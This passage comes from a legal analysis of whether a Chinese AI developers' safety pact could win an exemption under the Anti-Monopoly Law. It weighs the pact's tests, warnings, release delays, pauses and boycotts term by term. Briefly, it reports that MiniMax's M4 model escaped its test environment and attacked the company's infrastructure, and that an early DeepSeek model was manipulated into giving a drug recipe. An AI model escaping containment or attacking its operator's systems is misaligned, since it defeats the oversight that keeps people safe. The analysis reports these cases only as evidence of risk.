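Developers under investigation may be able to avoid a fine by offering to change their agreement. They must apply in writing, describing the suspected agreement, the steps they will take to remove its effects and the deadline for those steps. SAMR then considers how serious the conduct was, how long it lasted, how it affected society and whether the proposed steps would work.

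If SAMR accepts the companies' promises, it suspends the investigation and monitors the companies, which must report on their progress. It can end the investigation once they have kept their promises. It must resume the investigation if they break those promises, if the facts behind the suspension change significantly, or if they gave SAMR incomplete or false information.

SAMR cannot accept commitments on agreements that fix prices, limit output or divide markets, but this bar does not cover boycotts or limits on new technology. Suppose several developers have agreed to stop research on a dangerous kind of AI model and to boycott anyone who continues. They could offer to end the boycott, let each company make its own research decisions and keep only a shared warning system. If they had also agreed how many AI products each could sell, SAMR would have to refuse commitments on that part of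 the agreement.

Developers who spend months arguing that their pact is exempt may lose the chance to offer changes, because SAMR cannot suspend a case once it has found a monopoly agreement. They could prepare in advance both the evidence for keeping the whole pact and a shorter version to offer if SAMR is not persuaded.

Commitments are therefore a poor substitute for an exemption. An exemption would let the developers keep the restriction, whereas SAMR would accept commitments because they removed the restriction's effects. If the pact relied on the boycott or the research ban to be effective, the developers might avoid a fine but lose most of the safety benefit.

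### When officials asked for the agreement

Government pressure would not make a monopoly agreement lawful, but SAMR may reduce the penalty if the companies prove that a government body abused its powers to force them into it, openly or in disguise.

For the developer with 10 billion yuan in sales, that could mean a fine at the lower end of the range or below the usual minimum of 100 million yuan. The developer would need evidence of compulsion, such as a written instruction or a threat to withhold a licence. It would also have to accuse the government body of abusing its powers, and few companies would want to accuse a ministry that regulates them.

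Officials who want a safety pact could help more by giving it a legal basis before anyone signs, for example through the State Council. Without that basis, the developers would still face damages claims, because the rule on official pressure reduces only the regulator's penalty.

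## The AI safety pact tested term by term

No Chinese court or regulator seems to have ruled on an AI safety pact, so any answer about the six terms is a prediction. SAMR doesn't appear to have addressed the question in public either. According to China News Service, its plans for 2026–2030 name some new kinds of conduct to research, including algorithmic collusion and "killer acquisitions" (buying a young rival to shut it down). Safety cooperation isn't among those named.

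Chinese scholars have come closest to discussing an AI safety pact in their work on AI monopolies. Wang Lei, who teaches law at China University of Political Science and Law, proposes in *生成式人工智能垄断风险及其合作监管* (2026) that large technology companies regulate themselves while the competition regulator supervises them. Wang is concerned with monopoly rather than dangerous models, but accepts that self-regulation and the AML can work together.

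The table gives the likely result for each term if the signatories hold 30% or 85% of the market. Both figures are hypothetical.

| Term | Best ground | At 30% | At 85% | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: common tests | 2, unified standards | Lawful, probably without an exemption | Probably lawful if outsiders can use the tests | High |
| B: hazard warnings | 1, technological improvement | Lawful if warnings leave out business plans | The same, but parallel delays look more suspicious | Fairly high |
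| C: joint safety research | 1, technological improvement | Lawful, probably without an exemption | Probably lawful if companies can still do their own research | High |
| D: release threshold | 4, social public interest | Exemption unlikely | Possible for a short delay, unlikely for a ban | Low |
| E: compute cap or pause | 4, social public interest | Exemption very unlikely | Exemption very unlikely | Fairly high |
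| F: no dealings with non-signatories | 4, social public interest | Exemption very unlikely | Almost certainly no exemption | High |

### The market the pact would affect

China's main developers include large technology groups (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent) and younger companies such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. In *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* (2025), Chen Bing and Dong Siyan of Nankai University find both "low-level competition" and structural monopoly in the market for general-purpose models. Wang Lei traces the monopoly risk to large companies' control of the data and computing power that newcomers need. A start-up may therefore compete with a large group's models while renting that group's computers.

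The signatories' market share would depend on how SAMR or a court defined the market, and on whether it counted users or sales. The signatories might handle 30% of all requests to AI models in China, yet make 85% of the most capable models that anyone can download. A student could easily switch from a downloaded model to a chatbot website, but a hospital that runs a model on its own servers to keep patient records private could not. The relevant share could therefore be 30% for users like the student and 85% for users like the hospital.

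Users who download a model's weights can adapt the model, and they needn't worry that the developer will withdraw it or raise its price. But the developer can't recall the weights if it later discovers a danger.

Some companies now withhold part of a model from public release. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of M4, its new flagship, and said it would provide them separately to a few domestic research institutions. MiniMax found that M4 could break published encryption schemes with no known break, escape its closed test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. At about the same time, DeepSeek published a risk policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

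### What SAMR reportedly told the polysilicon makers

SAMR's action against the polysilicon alliance in January 2026 is the closest recent guide to how it might treat an agreement to hold back production. The industry had far more capacity than it could use, and China's six largest producers planned to raise about 50 billion yuan to buy and idle roughly a third of the country's capacity, according to pv magazine (2026). They owned nearly 2.5 million of about 3.2 million tonnes of capacity, or 78%. The financial news service Finet reports that a joint company was ready in December 2025, with ten shareholders including a subsidiary of the industry's trade association.

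SAMR called the association and the main producers to a closed meeting on 6 January. A leaked memo listed what they had to avoid, as OPIS's *China Solar Faces Regulatory Reset With Halt to Coordinated Controls* describes:

- agreements on capacity, how much of it to use, output, sales or prices
- any division of markets, output or profits according to how much each company had invested
- communication about sensitive information, including prices, costs and volumes

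The companies had until 20 January to submit corrective plans, according to TaiyangNews' *China Warns Polysilicon Firms Over Monopoly Risks*. OPIS notes that officials had not confirmed the meeting or its conclusions, though Trivium China's *Regulators strike down solar industry consolidation efforts* (2026) says several reputable sources confirmed the memo.

Ground 5 of Article 20 covers obvious overproduction in an economic downturn, so the polysilicon companies had a more specific ground than AI developers would. Finet adds that the meeting did not reject the original aim of reducing ruinous competition. But SAMR seems to have objected to companies pursuing that aim by agreement. The comparison with AI is limited because the polysilicon plan affected prices. Futures prices rose after the joint company was registered and fell by about 6% when news of the meeting spread.

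### Term A: common safety tests

Common safety tests would probably meet all four requirements for an exemption, if the signatories needed one at all. Developers already test their own models but can miss serious flaws. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an early DeepSeek model was easy to manipulate and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, reported in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that AI safety testing is becoming harder.

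China's first national standards on AI security deal with current harms more than with the dangers of the most advanced models, according to AI Safety in China. A common test of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen would therefore add to those standards. It would also be necessary for letting customers compare models, which separate tests cannot do. Companies could still keep their own tests.

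The main argument against A is its cost to small companies. Zhu Youping, a researcher at the government's State Information Center, says in 北京商报's *美国AI四巨头遭反垄断诉讼* (2026) that large companies can pay for safety tests, attacks by specialists and independent audits, but that the same requirements may be an almost impassable barrier for a start-up.

Suppose a full set of tests costs 3 million yuan. If the signatories have 30% of the market, a start-up can skip the tests and still find customers who don't require a test score. If they have 85%, banks and hospitals may refuse to buy any model without a score, and the start-up loses their business without anyone organising a boycott. The signatories could largely solve this by publishing the test materials, charging small companies less and accepting equivalent results from other laboratories.

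Publishing every result might be unwise, because a ranking of models by how much they help with biological weapons would also show criminals which one to choose. The signatories could publish whether each model passed and give the details only to the tester and the authorities. Customers would learn less but still have a common measure of safety.

### Term B: hazard warnings

If B needs an exemption, ground 1 fits, because a warning that helps other developers fix a flaw improves their technology. Warnings about criminals' methods fit ground 4 better, because their main purpose is to protect the public.

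For example, MiniMax could give other developers a useful warning by explaining how M4 escaped its test environment, how serious the weakness was and how to fix it, without mentioning its own business plans. The polysilicon memo, if accurate, makes a similar distinction, because the information it names is commercial.

To show that warnings work, the signatories could count the flaws that companies fixed after being warned. They could also explain that the channel had to be private because a public warning would reach attackers before developers had repaired their models.

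However, a private channel gives its members an advantage. In ProMarket, Madhavi Singh makes a similar criticism of Project Glasswing, an exclusive group Anthropic formed to find and fix weaknesses in critical software using its Claude Mythos model. Singh warns that the group could breach antitrust law and wants regulators to make sure it doesn't become a front for a cartel. If B's signatories held 85% of the market, the few developers outside might keep selling models with a flaw that everyone else had fixed. Their users would be less safe, and the signatories would gain customers. Sending urgent warnings to every developer able to keep them confidential would answer both objections.

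Some information is both a hazard warning and a business secret. A developer that reports "Our new model can break this kind of encryption" warns others of a danger, but also tells rivals that the capability is achievable. Removing the developer's name helps if thirty companies take part, but if only three could have built such a model, the others will probably guess whose it is.

B should still be lawful if the companies share only what they need to repair a flaw or stop misuse. If they also exchanged launch dates, they would struggle to prove that doing so was necessary, however serious the hazard.

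### Term C: joint safety research

Joint research is the easiest term to defend under ground 1. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, lists pooling resources among the forms of cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risks, but warns that fear of antitrust law may deter it.

Some safety research also needs several companies. Suppose researchers develop a method for detecting when a model deceives its user. A developer can test it on its own models, but it may fail on models trained differently. A joint project could test the method on ten companies' models and publish the results. That would be good evidence that the agreement is necessary, and customers of all ten companies would share in the benefit.

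The best argument against C is that companies would stop competing to make their models safer. A developer that might have spent heavily on detecting deception to win cautious customers might instead do only what the joint laboratory recommends. If the laboratory's method had a hidden weakness, every signatory's model would have it too. This matters much more if the pact covers 85% of the market than if it covers 30%, because at 30% the developers serving most of the market would still be trying other methods.

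The companies also need to define "safety research". A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably can make them safer, but it also makes them more useful. If the joint project gradually took over work that the companies would otherwise do separately to improve their products, a regulator could reasonably see it as a joint product team.

Even the 30% case would exceed some generous foreign limits for joint research. The International Center for Law & Economics has asked US regulators to adopt Europe's limit, a safe harbour of 25% for research cooperation. Companies above such a limit lose only a presumption in their favour. C would probably remain lawful even at 85%, provided every signatory could do competing research and use the joint results freely.

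### Term D: a threshold for release

Term D is the hardest to predict because both sides can use the same evidence. M4's capabilities suggest that holding back some models, or parts of them, would protect the public. But MiniMax restricted M4 on its own and DeepSeek wrote its own release policy, so an opponent would say that an agreement is unnecessary.

The signatories' best reply is that one careless release can undo everyone else's caution. Suppose ten Chinese developers can each build a model above the danger threshold, and each has a 10% chance of releasing its weights without adequate safeguards. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%. A pact changes this as follows, assuming that signatories always keep their promise:

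| Who signs | Chance of at least one unsafe release |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 65% |
| Three of the ten | 52% |
| Eight of the ten | 19% |

Measuring the pact by market share instead of the number of signatories leaves D with a similar difficulty. A pact covering 30% of the market would leave competition fairly healthy but do little for safety. A pact covering 85% could reduce the risk a great deal, but it would be much harder to show that it did not severely restrict competition. Foreign developers reduce the safety benefit of either pact. If five of them could release similar models with the same 10% chance, eight Chinese signatories would reduce the risk only from 79% to 52%.

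#### Who sets the threshold

If the signatories set the threshold themselves, they would invite suspicion that they chose it to suit their own models. An independent tester removes much of that suspicion, but only if the companies cannot replace it whenever they dislike a result. Each company could pay a fixed fee in advance and give up, for a set period, the power to dismiss the tester.

The threshold would look more neutral if it came from a public document. In September 2026 China released an updated AI risk framework while rejecting an American proposal to slow development, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Developers could base their threshold on such a framework if it described the relevant danger precisely enough to test.

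Hiring a tester would not take D outside the prohibition. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) considers an arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. It finds this easier to defend under US law than a direct agreement, but notes that one company's failed test can still stop another company's work. Chinese regulators would probably also consider more than the form of the contracts. MLex's *China's antitrust 'safe harbor' offers no cover for agreements with horizontal effects* (2026) reports that experts at a SAMR seminar in March 2026, including Zhang Chenying of Tsinghua University, warned that agreements with suppliers or customers get no safe harbour if they really coordinate competitors.

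D could restrict competition less than the scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead discusses. When a model fails a test under their scheme, other developers hear about it and pause work on similar models. D requires a developer to hold back only its own dangerous model. The tester would not have to tell the other signatories about a failure, so the signatories would have less opportunity to coordinate their launches.

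#### A delay or a ban

As worded, D delays a model until its developer shows that safeguards work. For open-weight models, this could become a permanent ban. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the developer may never be able to meet this condition.

A fixed delay makes the most sense for reducing the risk of cyberattacks. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, delaying the release of its weights by 90 days gives the software's makers time to fix those flaws. The delay would help much less against biological weapons, because people would be just as vulnerable to a new disease afterward.

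Preventing an epidemic fits ground 4 best but may require a long ban, while preventing cyberattacks fits a little less well but could require only a short delay. The signatories could also show more easily that a delay to prevent cyberattacks benefits consumers, since many businesses that use AI models also use the vulnerable software. They could still offer a restricted version during the delay, as MiniMax did with M4.

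The version of D with the best chance would therefore delay models with specified cyber capabilities by up to 90 days, using a threshold set by an independent tester. Even with 85% of the market, its members could argue that they remained free to compete on everything else and that users lost full access only for a short time. An exemption would still be somewhat less likely than not, given how strictly the courts have treated other claims. A permanent ban based on a threshold chosen by the signatories would probably fail.

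American experts disagree about whether safety can justify such agreements. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one panelist objected that competition regulators should not weigh other kinds of benefit against harm to competition. That objection doesn't apply in China, because ground 4 requires regulators to consider public interests. Another panelist warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. That warning is relevant to China too, and is a good reason to keep the signatories away from the threshold.

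### Term E: a compute cap or a pause

Whether a pause can be necessary when other developers continue depends on its purpose. If the aim is to prevent anyone from building an AI system that escapes human control, a pause in China fails at the first proof. Developers elsewhere could still build one, even if the pact's members held 85% of the Chinese market.

The signatories could choose a narrower aim, such as preventing accidents during their own training. M4's attacks on MiniMax's infrastructure suggest that such accidents are a real danger, and a pause would reduce it whatever foreign companies did. But the pause would be hard to justify as necessary, because each company could strengthen its own security instead, as MiniMax did after the attacks.

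Developers have some evidence that they cannot slow down alone. Huamani reports that senior employees of leading American companies signed a statement in July 2026 about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Felstead recalls that a 2023 open letter asking every developer to pause for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures but did not persuade any developer. Zhu explains in 北京商报 that a company with a model one version ahead may gain users and investors as well as sales.

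An opponent could, however, cite two more recent examples to show that companies can pause by themselves. In late November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to 21世纪经济报道's *AI两巨头同时给大模型踩刹车，为紧急避险也为垄断获利？* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that it had earlier paused the training and evaluation of its strongest model for safety reasons. The signatories would reply that a six-week pause is much easier to sustain than a year-long one.

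They could also agree to pause only once named foreign developers had verifiably stopped. Anthropic has described a similar condition for joining a pause. Such a condition would make the pause more effective, but it would also remove the foreign competition that might have limited the harm in China. Governments would be better placed to negotiate such an arrangement and check compliance.

A compute cap restricts less than a pause, and if it is high enough, it affects only the largest developers and lets smaller ones catch up. But computing power is an imprecise measure of danger. A harmless translation model might exceed the cap while a smaller model trained to write malicious software stayed below it. D targets danger more precisely because its threshold is based on what a model can do.

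E is also the term that most resembles the polysilicon plan. The producers wanted to idle factories, and the signatories would idle chips or use fewer for training. Both groups would save money by doing less. If the developers kept charging the same subscription fees, customers would be paying for improvements they no longer received. The signatories could point out that they had made no agreement about prices, but they would still have to show that customers gained from the pause.

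The political climate is unfavourable too. China's commerce ministry criticised Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry may have objected less to the slowdown than to the rest of his essay, which urged Washington not to sell advanced chips to China. But in December, Chinese AI experts also rejected a slowdown, arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Analysts in Global Times thought the American companies mainly wanted to protect their dominance (*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026). Chinese developers who proposed a pause should expect the same suspicion.

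An exemption for E is very unlikely at either market share. The version with the best chance would be a pause of a few weeks that covered only runs using a training method in which several companies had discovered the same serious flaw. Even then, the signatories would have to explain why a warning under B was not enough.

### Term F: refusing to deal with non-signatories

F excludes companies that haven't signed the pact, which is a poor way to tell unsafe companies from mere rivals. A careful developer that rejects the pact because it dislikes the compute cap would lose its suppliers, while a careless one that signs would keep them.

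The signatories could base the boycott on a developer's conduct instead of on whether it had signed the pact. For example, they might refuse computing power to any developer, including a signatory, that released a model with specified dangerous capabilities and no working safeguards. This rule would be easier to connect to ground 4, but it would still be a joint boycott, and the signatories would have to prove that they needed one.

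They would argue that D cannot work without a penalty. Signatories that delay their models while outsiders sell similar ones lose customers and may leave the pact. This is a real problem, but it can be reduced without a boycott. The tester could publish which companies comply, and each cloud provider could then decide for itself whom to supply. If the danger were urgent, the signatories could report it to the authorities.

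Denying a developer computing power is also particularly harmful to competition. Wang Lei identifies restricted access to key inputs and foundation models as the main form of monopoly risk in generative AI. If the signatories held 85% of the market and owned most of the suitable computers, a developer outside the pact might have to close. If they held 30%, the developer could probably find another supplier, but then the boycott would not prevent the dangerous release.

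*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that boycotts, including refusals to produce certain products, are usually illegal per se under American law, but that some Supreme Court opinions have treated the standards professions set for their own members more favourably. This does little to help F in China, because F concerns whom a developer has joined, while professional standards usually concern what a practitioner does.

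F would almost certainly fail as written. The conduct-based version would have a slightly better chance, but each company would be safer deciding for itself whom to supply.

### Changes that would strengthen the pact

The signatories should start by dropping E and F and putting D in a separate agreement from A, B and C. Most of the remaining improvements concern who can take part, what the companies tell each other and what evidence they keep. In *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield considered AI cooperation under EU law, which has a similar exemption, and suggested ways to reduce the conflicts they found. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the American companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but also suggest how to structure safety talks.

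**Open membership.** Any developer should be able to join on the same terms, leave without a penalty and use the tests without joining. Developers need to pass some security checks before receiving confidential warnings, because a reckless company could misuse the warnings. The signatories should publish those checks and let an independent person decide whether an applicant passes.

**Published criteria.** The pact should describe the danger in terms an outsider could test. "Helps novices complete these five laboratory tasks" is better than "poses an unacceptable risk", although the tester may have to keep the tasks themselves secret. A company that fails should receive reasons and a chance to appeal. If the signatories later want a different threshold, they should publish the scientific evidence for changing it.

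**Separate business decisions.** Each company should set its own prices, choose its own features and decide when to launch a model that has passed. A shared launch calendar would be convenient for the tester, but it would create antitrust risk for the companies. The tester can schedule each company's tests privately instead.

**Limits on shared data.** A standard warning form could have spaces for the flaw, its severity, how to reproduce it and how to fix it, but none for costs, customers or launch dates. China's official antitrust compliance guidelines, *经营者反垄断合规指南* (2024), let companies identify the activities and jobs in which they are most likely to break the law. Under the pact, the jobs with the highest risk would be those of engineers who meet their counterparts from rival companies. Those engineers should not also plan product launches, and a competition lawyer should keep a record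 of every meeting.

**An end date.** All of D could expire after 12 months unless an independent review found it was still needed. Each delay should also have its own time limit, so that a slow tester can't keep a model blocked. But a danger may outlast the deadline, in which case the signatories could ask the authorities to act.

**Recorded evidence of benefit.** Each company should finish its own tests and deposit the results with the tester before the common tests begin. If, for example, the companies find 40 serious flaws in ten models and the common tests reveal another 25, the signatories can show a court a measured benefit. They should also record how long each model was delayed, any harm to users from the delay, and whether similar models were available elsewhere. If the common tests find nothing new, the signatories should reconsider whether the pact is necessary.

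Some of these changes make the pact less effective. A company that can leave freely may do so just before releasing a dangerous model, and the signatories can't easily punish it without returning to something like F. Felstead notes that a related problem arises under US law, because firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties make a pause more likely to work but also help to prove that competitors agreed to restrict output.

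SAMR could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance. Most of the American panel rejected a special exemption for AI safety, but many of its members wanted regulatory guidance. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) also argues that US policymakers already have the tools they need. Chinese developers could ask for guidance at meetings like the one in June 2026, when, TMTPost reports, SAMR met the heads of seven companies, from industries including AI, to discuss fair competition. They could sensibly start by asking about A, B and C, because SAMR could answer without deciding how dangerous a model must be before competitors may delay it.
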